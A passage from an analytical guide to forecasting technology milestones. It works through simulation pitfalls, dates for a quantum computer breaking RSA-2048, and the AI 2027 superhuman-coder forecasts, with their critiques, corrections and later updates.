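The mixture's median is 9.3 years, a little earlier than the exponential's. But the mixture takes about 27 years to reach 95% probability, compared with 18 for the exponential, because a quarter of the mixture's weight is on a curve that may need several decades.

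### Why a hyperbolic curve looks precise

All three curves have the same uncertainty about noise, initial growth and the milestone level, but the accelerating curve gives a much narrower range of dates. It is rising by 2.7 doublings a year when it reaches ten doublings, so an error of 3.3 doublings in the milestone level moves the date by only about 1.2 years, compared with 3.3 years on the exponential. With all sources of uncertainty included, the standard deviation of the date is about 1.7 years, compared with 4 years on the exponential.

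This precision depends on each doubling taking exactly 10% less time than the one before. The central date is 8.0 years if the reduction is 5% and 5.4 years if it is 15%. A forecaster who fixes the reduction at 10% therefore leaves out an error at least as large as the one from the milestone level.

titotal found this omission in the original simulation behind the AI 2027 forecast. Every accelerating run used a reduction of exactly 10%, although a later version let it vary. A Reddit user tested the simulation by changing the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That puts the start 36 doublings further back, which would add 13 years at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. Yet the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, while the median was 2035.

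The mixture in the table has a similar gap between its most likely year and its median. The accelerating curve gives the seventh year a probability of 24%, whereas the exponential gives no year more than about 10%. The seventh year is therefore the most likely in the mixture, even though the accelerating curve has only a quarter of the weight and the median is more than two years later. A forecast that quotes only the most likely year mostly reflects the curve with the narrowest spread.

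### Common mistakes in simulations

Simulations often start every run from the same level, as if the latest measurement were exact. The original AI 2027 simulation started every run at 15 minutes, although METR's estimates had clear error bars. If the latest value in the ten-year example is one doubling too high, the gap appears to be 9 doublings and the drift 1.1 doublings a year, so the forecast is 8.2 years instead of 10.

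Drawing linked parameters independently also gives the wrong range of dates. In a regression on past values, a line that is too steep usually also ends too high, and both errors make the date too early. For the regression in the example, the correct standard deviation for when the line crosses the milestone level is 0.73 years, but drawing the slope and the present height separately gives 0.55. Separate draws can also make the range too wide. Lee and Whitmore point out that data consisting only of crossing times mainly determine the ratio of the gap to the drift. Drawing the gap and the drift separately therefore produces many combinations that the data rule out.

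A *bootstrap* avoids the problem by keeping the estimates from each fit together. Huang and colleagues generate artificial data from their fitted model, refit the model to those data, and repeat. Each refit gives a complete set of parameters that a forecaster can use for one run. The results still depend on the fitted model being roughly right.

Another mistake is to vary the parameters carefully but use only one curve. Even with all its uncertainties included, the exponential in the table gives a 3% chance that the milestone will take more than 20 years, while the mixture gives 10%. Running the exponential more times would never reveal this difference. The AI 2027 forecasters did better because they each gave roughly 40% to an exponential and 40% to an accelerating curve.

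Many simulations imply that the milestone is certain to arrive, because a random walk with positive drift eventually crosses any level. Multiplying the simulated probabilities by a 90% chance that the milestone is reachable moves the mixture's median from 9.3 years to 10.1.

Runs that haven't reached the milestone when the simulation stops should count as "not by this date", but software may drop them as missing values. On the slowing curve, 16% of runs still haven't reached it after 30 years. Dropping them would lower the median from about 16 years to 14, because they are the slowest runs.

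## Worked case: when a quantum computer will break RSA-2048

RSA is a common encryption scheme that is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into two primes. In RSA-2048 that number has 2,048 binary digits (bits), or 617 decimal digits. The record for ordinary computers is 896 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher set this record in September 2026 with the company's Claude model and idle graphics chips, and that 2,048 bits are still out of reach for such machines. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently.

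A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which are easily disturbed. On today's machines, an operation on two qubits typically fails a few times in a thousand. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that factoring RSA-2048 takes about 6.5 billion operations of the most resource-intensive type alone. The machine therefore has to combine many *physical qubits* into each *logical qubit* and keep correcting errors as it runs. To predict when a quantum computer will break RSA-2048, a forecaster needs to know how many physical qubits that takes, how good they must be, and when someone will have them.

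### The forecast of 2020

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) collected published figures for quantum computers from 2003 to the first half of 2020. These included 52 qubit counts, 40 of them with an error rate for two-qubit operations. For the forecast, they used 39 results on superconducting machines, the type that Google and IBM build from very cold electrical circuits.

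More qubits are of little use if they are too noisy, so Sevilla and Riedel combined the two measures into an index. It assumes the surface code, an error-correction scheme for qubits on a flat grid, which works only if the error rate is below about 1%. The index divides the number of physical qubits, *N*, by the number that the surface code would need for one logical qubit with an error rate of 10^−18. If *p* is the physical error rate, then

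**index = *N* / [4 × log(√10 × *p* / 10^−18) / log(0.01 / *p*) + 1]²**

They treated one unit as enough for proof-of-concept fault tolerance and 4,100 units as enough to break RSA-2048. The second figure comes from a known method that needed about two logical qubits per bit of the key. The table applies the formula.

| Physical error rate | Physical qubits per unit | Physical qubits for 4,100 units |
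|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46,800 | 192 million |
| 0.3% | 15,200 | 62 million |
| 0.1% | 3,970 | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 900 | 3.7 million |

Only 12 machines had error rates low enough for the index to be defined, too few for a reliable trend. Sevilla and Riedel instead fitted one straight line to the logarithm of record qubit counts and another to the logarithm of record error rates, then extended both lines and calculated the index from them. To get a range of dates, they repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data. A typical resample contained just 11 record qubit counts and 6 record error rates.

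The fits give a 90% confidence interval of early 2026 to early 2033 for reaching one unit, with a median of early 2030. For breaking RSA-2048, the interval is mid-2039 to mid-2058, with a median of early 2050. The best superconducting machine of 2019 scored 0.0063 units, about 19 doublings short of the 4,100 needed for RSA-2048. Reaching that level by 2039 therefore requires about one doubling a year on average, and reaching it by 2050 requires one every 19 months.

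In their abstract, Sevilla and Riedel give the early end of each range: a less than 5% chance of proof-of-concept fault tolerance before 2026, and a less than 5% chance of breaking RSA-2048 before 2039. They considered the model optimistic because it follows records instead of typical machines, combines the best qubit count with the best error rate even if no single machine has both, and assumes that both keep improving exponentially. They doubted that error rates would, since engineers may find it ever harder to perfect a single operation and may gain more by adding qubits. If the model is too optimistic, breaking RSA-2048 before 2039 is even less likely than it implies. The same bias makes 2050 a poor central estimate, and the data don't show how large the correction should be.

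In hindcasts, nine of ten later records fell inside the model's 90% ranges, by the paper's count. But those forecasts covered only one to four years ahead, and the ranges were wide. For example, the range for 2019, based on data up to 2018, ran from 0.0013 to 0.08 units, a factor of about 60. Refitting the model to data from 2014 onwards, when superconducting machines with more than two qubits appeared, gave substantially earlier dates.

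### Did fault tolerance arrive before 2026?

Whether the milestone was reached in time depends on how it is defined. If a larger error-correcting code only has to make fewer errors, a superconducting machine met the deadline. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports that on Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, each step up in code size cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14, and the best logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical one. *Nature* published the result in 2025. Google only stored information in this experiment, without computing on it, and identified the errors afterwards.

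Sevilla and Riedel defined a proof of concept as one unit on the index, and by that definition their forecast was right. Willow would score under 0.03 even with an error rate of 0.1%. IBM's Condor, the largest superconducting machine listed in *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), has 1,121 qubits and would score 0.28 at the same error rate. It would need an error rate of about 0.016% to reach one unit. One unit is a high threshold for a proof of concept because the index requires logical qubits good enough for very long computations.

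Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026) give a stricter definition in *Scalable logical qubits*, where they complain that people use "logical qubit" for very different achievements. They require continual error correction, a complete set of fault-tolerant operations with errors decoded in real time, an error rate that falls predictably as the code grows, and a credible way to make hundreds or thousands of copies.

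Superconducting machines did not meet that standard in autumn 2026 either. In *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor*, Harper, Kolesnikow and colleagues (2026) entangled logical qubits on a 120-qubit IBM chip and transferred states between them. Their larger code performed only about as well as the best smaller ones. In one experiment with three logical qubits, they kept 1.2% of the runs, and discarding so many would be unworkable in a long computation. They also left out non-Clifford operations, which general quantum computation requires and the surface code cannot perform directly.

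Machines usually perform these operations with specially prepared "magic states". In October, Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) announced in *Bringing the magic* that Google had shown an efficient way to make them on its own superconducting hardware. The most accurate error correction is on a different type of machine, Quantinuum's Helios, for which Hughes (2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0005% in *A new record in quantum error correction*. Helios uses trapped ions, so it falls outside the 2020 forecast.

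Physical error rates still matter a great deal because they affect how large the code must be, and the number of physical qubits in each logical qubit grows roughly with the square of the code size. At Willow's factor of 2.14 per step up in code size, cutting the logical error rate a trillionfold would take 36 steps. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, the surface code should give a factor of about ten per step, so 12 steps would be enough.

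### The milestone level fell

Sevilla and Riedel treated the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 as fixed over time. At an error rate of 0.1%, their figure was 16 million, close to the 20 million that Gidney and Ekerå calculated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019). In 2025, Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million under the same hardware assumptions.

The largest change was in the arithmetic. The new method works with remainders after division by many small primes, and it keeps only the leading digits of the result. This cuts the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to about 1,400. Most of them are idle at any moment, and Gidney packs those into 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352. A more efficient way of making magic states saves more space. In exchange, the computation takes up to a week instead of eight hours.

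Gidney wrote that he saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Within a year, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) changed one of them and brought the estimate below 100,000 qubits. It kept the error rate and speed but allowed connections between qubits that are not neighbours, which permits codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. The computation takes about a month, and the hardware needs wiring that a simple grid does not have.

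The number of years saved by a lower qubit requirement depends on how fast qubit counts grow. Gershteyn and Alber assume that the qubit count of the best machine doubles every 1.0 to 2.5 years. Lowering the requirement from 20 million qubits to one million removes 4.3 doublings, which saves 4.3 years if the count doubles every year, 8.6 years if it doubles every two years, and 10.8 years if it doubles every 2.5 years. The next reduction, to 100,000 qubits, removes another 3.3 doublings. The table counts from Condor's 1,121 qubits in December 2026.

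| Qubits required | Doublings to go | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 14.1 | 2041 | 2055 | 2062 |
| 1 million | 9.8 | 2037 | 2047 | 2051 |
| 100,000 | 6.5 | 2033 | 2040 | 2043 |

These dates assume that every qubit is good enough and that the machine works as soon as it has enough of them. Gershteyn and Alber add 2 to 12 years between having enough qubits and having a working machine. The doubling time is also doubtful. Condor, which IBM announced in December 2023, was still among the largest machines in Gershteyn and Alber's survey of June 2026, so the record had not doubled in two and a half years. Companies may have been working on better qubits instead of more of them, but in that case qubit counts are the wrong measure of progress.

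The number of qubits required may keep falling. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts it at about a billion in 2010 and a million in 2025, a halving every year and a half, though the early estimates used different assumptions. Gershteyn and Alber allow for a halving only every 4 to 20 years. The historical pace can't last long, because in about nine years it would reduce a requirement of 100,000 physical qubits to one for each of Gidney's 1,400 logical qubits, with none left for error correction.

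Other designs are hard to place on the same scale. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe et al., 2026) estimates that about 23,000 cat qubits, whose hardware suppresses one of the two kinds of error, could factor RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. This assumes that the suppressed error occurs about once a century per qubit. If it occurs once an hour, the estimate rises to 45,000 qubits.

The required level could also go back up. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's estimate assumes a grid with no broken qubits. On IBM's 120-qubit chip, Harper and colleagues had to work around poor components to bring the larger code's error rate down from 1.9% to 0.9% per round. A machine a thousand times larger will contain many more poor components.

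### Neven's law

Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, claimed in 2019 that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a double-exponential rate. He reasoned that each extra qubit can double the work an ordinary computer must do to simulate the quantum computer. If the number of qubits, *n*, grows exponentially, then 2^*n* grows double-exponentially. Neven's evidence came from tests over one winter, in which Google needed first a laptop, then a desktop computer and then its server network to reproduce the output of its improving chips. Those three steps are too few to show whether the growth was double-exponential, exponential or a single large improvement.

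Even if the claim were true, it would make little difference to forecasts for RSA-2048, because it concerns how hard a quantum computer is to simulate classically, and breaking RSA-2048 depends on how many qubits the machine has. Going from 50 qubits to 100 multiplies the simulation work, which scales as 2^*n*, by about 10^15, but it is only one doubling towards a million qubits. Exponential growth in qubits is enough to make the simulation work grow double-exponentially, and Sevilla and Riedel had already assumed exponential growth in qubits.

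The mathematician Gil Kalai rejected Neven's law in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019). He argued that qubit quality could not rise far above what engineers had already achieved, and predicted that they would have trouble building even small surface codes of good quality. Willow's results are strong evidence against that argument, but not evidence for a double exponential.

Even a simple exponential trend has less support for quantum computers than it had for chips. A workshop report, *Next Steps in Quantum Computing* (2019), found no consensus that quantum computing would have its own Moore's law. Sales of each generation of chips paid for the next, but quantum computers still had too few useful applications to start such a cycle.

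### Dates from company roadmaps

A forecaster can also extrapolate from what companies say they will build, rather than from past records. Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*, take the qubit counts in a company's published roadmap, fill the gaps and extend the series exponentially, and divide by the number of physical qubits per logical qubit. Their calculator predicts that RSA-2048 will be broken in 2034 based on IBM's roadmap, 2033 based on IonQ's (trapped ions) and 2028 based on QuEra's (neutral atoms). They call the roadmaps overly optimistic, particularly QuEra's.

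The calculator is also optimistic about error correction. It starts with 264 physical qubits per logical qubit for IBM, 100 for QuEra and 32 for IonQ, and lowers each figure by 23% a year. That rate is based on IBM's figures of 400 in 2023 and 50 planned for 2033, but the drop between them is only 19% a year. Under these assumptions, IonQ would need just four physical qubits per logical qubit by 2033, while Webster and colleagues' design uses about 70.

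QuEra's date looks worst. It requires about 94,000 atoms in 2028, assuming one logical qubit per bit of the key, as the calculator's linear setting implies. The largest array in Gershteyn and Alber's survey had 1,180 atoms, so the count would have to double about every four months. Neutral atoms are also slow. Webster and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 in a month would take 9.5 million qubits with an error rate of 0.1% and a thousandth of the speed they assume for superconducting qubits.

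Other roadmap-based work gives similar dates. *Brace for impact* (2025) compares company plans with resource estimates and marks a window from 2027 to 2033, which it describes as an overlay, not a prediction. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) calculates a separate date for each requirement. It projects that error rates and coding efficiency will be good enough by about 2029, but that there will not be enough logical qubits until about 2032. The later date assumes that the number of logical qubits triples every year, as IBM plans.

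These forecasts are less independent than they look, because they are based on many of the same announcements. A company's roadmap is also partly a sales document, but it contains information that past records lack, since the company knows what it is building and may be able to pay for faster growth.

### Which inputs drive the disagreement

| Forecast | Hardware growth | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
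| Sevilla and Riedel | Records from 2007 to 2020 | 4,100 index units | 5% by 2039, 50% by 2050 |
| Mejia and colleagues, IBM | Company roadmap | About 50,000 physical qubits | 2034 |
| Mejia and colleagues, QuEra | Company roadmap | About 94,000 physical qubits | 2028 |
| Gershteyn and Alber, hardware model | Doubling every 1.0 to 2.5 years | 0.5 million or more, slowly falling | About 2052, for elliptic-curve keys |

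The calculator's physical-qubit figures follow from its ratios. The last row covers the keys that protect Bitcoin, and breaking them needs a machine of broadly similar size.

Much of the gap comes from the milestone level. At an error rate of 0.1%, Gidney's million qubits equal about 250 index units, four doublings below 4,100. With the rest of Sevilla and Riedel's model unchanged, that moves their 5% date from 2039 to about 2035 and their median from 2050 to about 2044. With Webster and colleagues' 100,000 qubits, the dates become roughly 2032 and 2038. This lower level accounts for about 12 of the 16 years between the original median and the calculator's date for IBM. It also means that 2039 no longer works as an optimistic bound, because Sevilla and Riedel were generous about hardware but did not allow for better algorithms and codes.

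Most of the remaining spread in forecast dates comes from assumptions about hardware growth. Company roadmaps converge on 100,000 or more physical qubits by the early 2030s, according to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026). Reaching 100,000 by the start of 2032 would require the qubit count to double about every nine months from Condor's level, faster than any rate in Gershteyn and Alber's range. If breaking RSA-2048 requires 100,000 qubits, the fastest and slowest rates in that range give dates ten years apart.

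The computer's speed affects the calculator's dates much less, because Shor's algorithm has such a large advantage over classical factoring methods that even a slow quantum computer would be faster once it had enough qubits. In Gershteyn and Alber's simulation, too, the doubling time and the qubit requirement cause most of the spread in dates.

The combined forecast also gives half its weight to surveys of experts, who expect the milestone around 2038 to 2040, over a decade earlier than the hardware model does. It puts the chance of reaching the milestone by 2035 at about one in six. Raising the surveys' weight from a quarter to three-quarters increases that chance from 8% to 24%, and data on qubits can't show which weight is right.

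## Worked case: when AI will surpass the best programmers and AI researchers

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. It also published a forecast of when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, used two models. The simpler one extends METR's time-horizon trend, and its central dates are easy to work out by hand.

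### The dates in the horizon model

The model starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the time horizon needed for the milestone at 1.5 months. Lifland set it at ten years because he thought METR's tasks were much easier than a real engineer's work.

These are working months and years. At 2,000 hours a year, 1.5 months is 250 hours, or 1,000 times the starting level, which takes 10.0 doublings to reach. Ten years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting level, which takes 16.3 doublings. The forecasters gave 40% to 45% weight each to an exponential and to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and gave the rest to slower growth. The table counts months from April 2025 and adds two other rates of shortening for comparison.

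| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland) | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 months (January 2029) | 73 months (May 2031) | never |
| Each doubling 5% shorter | 36 months (April 2028) | 51 months (July 2029) | 90 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months (September 2027) | 37 months (May 2028) | 45 months |
| Each doubling 15% shorter | 24 months (April 2027) | 28 months (August 2027) | 30 months |

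The forecasters' milestone levels differ by a factor of 80, so the dates differ by 28 months on the exponential but only eight months on their accelerating curve. Reading the levels as clock time, with 24 hours in every day, would add about two doublings to each level. This would delay the exponential dates by nearly ten months and the accelerating ones by three months at most.

The simulation drew the first doubling time at random, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Every wait in the table is proportional to that number, so on the exponential Jurkovic's level could be 25 to 90 months away. The simulation also added a few months for the new coder to become cheap. Then it shortened the whole wait on the assumption that better AI would speed up AI research, so even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially in calendar time.

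### The starting level and the 10%

titotal's critique appeared in June 2025. One of its main complaints was that the simulation fixed both the starting horizon and the 10% reduction, when neither was known exactly. The table shows how much the second omission matters. Varying the reduction between 5% and 15% moves Lifland's date by almost two years, three times as much as the difference between the two milestone levels does on the 10% curve.

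The forecasters did not think that uncertainty about the starting horizon would change the forecast much, and the arithmetic mostly supports this. If the true horizon was 7.5 minutes, reaching Jurkovic's level takes one more doubling, which adds 4.5 months on the exponential curve and less than two months on the accelerating one.

A more awkward objection was that the accelerating curve becomes infinite after 45 months even if the horizon starts at a few nanoseconds. In late 2025, the forecasters replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the doubling time depends on what AI can already do, not on the date. Anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should therefore also assume a much longer doubling time.

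Going back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds takes 36 halvings. If each earlier doubling was longer than the next by the same proportion, the 36 doublings would last about 160 years. The original curve kept the first doubling at 4.5 months, so they delay Jurkovic's date by only about 15 months. The reply therefore rebuts the nanosecond example, but it also means that a forecaster who changes either the starting horizon or the first doubling time without adjusting the other is describing a different curve.

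### Reasons for the bend

The original forecast gave four arguments that horizons would grow faster than exponentially. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training, and Grok 3 only one month after. titotal pointed out that this supports the opposite conclusion, because a shrinking delay brings public releases closer together and makes progress look faster than it is. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

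Another argument was that growth had recently sped up, with a doubling time of 3.5 months over 2024–2025 compared with seven months over 2019–2025. A one-time switch to a faster exponential or a lucky year would produce the same data. The forecasters conceded that this was weak evidence and said they relied more on the two remaining arguments, which concern the nature of long tasks.

The first of these is that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. A one-minute task mostly tests whether the AI knows something, while a task that takes many months repeatedly tests planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that gets better at those skills gets better at all long tasks at once, so later doublings should come more easily. titotal objected that there are too few worked examples for long tasks.

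The second is the argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing, the trend has to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

titotal found an infinite horizon hard to make sense of, since a person given unlimited time could do a great deal. There was also a technical problem, which the forecasters had raised themselves in the original write-up. METR grades an AI by its own success rate, not by whether it beats a human. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, even a superhuman AI would eventually drop below 80%.

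Lifland answered with a thought experiment about a human coder sped up a hundredfold, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The coder would therefore reach the 80% threshold at any task length where an ordinary person succeeds at least 2% of the time. This assumes the coder can tell which attempt worked, which is reasonable for a program with good tests but much less so for a year of research whose value nobody can check quickly.

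Even if the argument is right that the curve must bend at some point, a forecaster still needs to know when. Lifland's intuition was that the bend would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model, and concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones.

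If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months until it reaches a 40-hour week, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, Jurkovic's level arrives after 44 months. That is only one month earlier than on the plain exponential, so acceleration that starts at a week comes almost too late to affect this milestone. Lifland's level arrives after about 60 months, compared with 37 on the original accelerating curve. In June 2025 Lifland revised the model partway towards this shape, with about a 90% chance that growth would eventually become superexponential, often after a delay. titotal didn't see a good reason for that shape either.

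### The hindcast and the code error

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025, which its makers had not done before publishing it. With Jurkovic's central estimates, the accelerating curve missed METR's earlier measurements badly. The "exponential" came closer but was still a loose fit. The part of the model that dealt with research speed did worse. It implied that in 2022 AI had multiplied the speed of research by about 0.6, as if the tools of the time had been holding researchers back. Jurkovic's own guess was that they had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

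The cause was a programming error. The model increased the research multiplier from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5, Lifland's estimate for when the superhuman coder arrived. It grew the whole multiplier by a constant factor for each unit of progress, so the halfway value was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the constant factor only to the part above 1, which is AI's contribution. That part should have grown from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a halfway multiplier of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Extended backwards, the intended version approaches 1 and never goes below it.

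The error's effect on the date can be reconstructed for Lifland's exponential, whose 73 months are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The simulation treated the growth of computing power as unaffected by AI, so it averaged the research multiplier with a 1 for computing power. It then divided each month of progress by that average. This shortens the 73 months to about 38 calendar months with the error and about 48 with the intended path. The difference of about 10 months is close to the nine months by which the forecasters reported that their median moved when they fixed the error.

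After the correction, the accelerating curve fitted the older data much better and the exponential fitted worse. The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributed the good fit to luck, since nobody had checked it beforehand. It also warned against relying too heavily on hindcasts, because METR's series combines three sets of tasks with different properties. That is fair, but this hindcast had just revealed a mistake that shifted a published forecast by nine months.

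The corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median in the horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500 and maintained that the model had been useful, because the alternative was relying on intuition alone.

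The second model, which the forecasters preferred, began with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then added time for what the benchmark left out. In the write-up, they fitted an S-curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling a third above the best human's score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI was already almost at its maximum. The code used neither curve, only a range of dates that each forecaster had entered. The forecasters agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point, said they had been short of time, and later dropped the step.

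In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thought the objections were excellent but that titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics. That criticism may be right about the overall verdict, but it hardly applies to the multiplier, which would be an error in any field.

### Six curves, eighteen months later

titotal proposed no replacement model. The critique ended with six curves that someone could defend from the same data, given a plausible story for ignoring the points that fitted badly. The forecasters liked this part and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog.

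| Reading of the data in mid-2025 | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster exponential of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gentler accelerating curve fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
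| An S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

Some of these dates have passed. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon at the benchmark frontier was 26.7 hours by September 2026. That is about a tenth of Jurkovic's 250 hours, so the first two curves rose too fast. It is also well above the S-curve's ceiling, though titotal had called that ceiling arbitrary. The three curves in the middle could still be right.

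The April 2025 inputs look better when we leave out the research speed-ups. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten months after the forecast. The plain exponential gives 72 minutes for that date and the accelerating curve gives 81. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so some of the agreement may be chance. Even taken at face value, the agreement supports the starting level and the doubling time, but we can't use it to tell whether the trend is accelerating, because the two curves were only nine minutes apart.

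In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared the wider scenario with events. In February they found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the scenario's main authors.

The scenario was much further off when measured against real work. Naam calculated that its 80% horizons were 111 times those in OpenAI's internal research and 114 times those in Google's. Lifland tried to allow for that kind of gap by setting his level at ten years, which is 80 times Jurkovic's. A high milestone level can allow for a constant gap, but not for one that keeps growing, as Naam believes this one does.

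### From time horizons to coding uplift

In December 2025 the group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. It forecasts when AI will become an *automated coder*, which happens when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Progress in the model depends on *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The METR horizon is used only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The new model also accounts for diminishing returns to research, and its central estimate is that each doubling is 8% shorter than the last, instead of 10%.

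Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) because of METR's revised tasks and several new models. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

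On a plain exponential starting from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, the shorter doubling time brings Kokotajlo's date forward by about 18 months, and the lower milestone level brings it forward by another six months. The shorter doubling time is supported by data. The lower level is harder to judge, because Kokotajlo chose it after seeing how well an AI was doing. He may have learned that one-year tasks were closer to the real milestone than he had thought. But if a forecaster lowers the level whenever progress is impressive, every good result is counted once in the trend and again in the lower level.

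By August the forecasters were looking for a different measure, for two reasons that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed so strongly about how much the trend bends that their dates were far apart. titotal had made much the same criticisms fourteen months earlier.

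They now preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtracted 1 from it, estimated how long the remainder takes to double, and extended that trend to the uplift they expected of an automated coder. An uplift of 1.5 leaves 0.5 and an uplift of 2 leaves 1, so going from 1.5 to 2 is one doubling. As a second check, they extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Uplift is a much closer measure of the milestone than a benchmark horizon, but the record is short, and much of it consists of engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. The switch moved the dates only slightly earlier.

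### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The August forecast lasted less than three months. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, hiring and AI use.

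The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Before October 2025 it rose by about 15 points a year, and in the following year it rose by about 29, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reported from one of METR's charts. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

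When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, so the competitors' scores hide some of the difference.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

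Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. The distinction matters for a forecast because a one-time jump of 14 points on top of the usual 15 would also add up to 29 in a year, but the index would go back to rising by 15 the year after.

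### A result the model had thought unlikely

Lifland and colleagues use METR's figures to attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI alone. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which added to the original rate of 1 gives about 1.7. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI gives that much help only about five months later.

Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of this below 4%. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also underestimated the speed-up, expecting 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, although Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5 six weeks before METR's report.

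The size of this miss depends on which of METR's numbers one uses. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and the same 80% share, AI's contribution falls to about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. The 80% share is a guess, and the forecasters' revision depends on it as much as on the measured scores.

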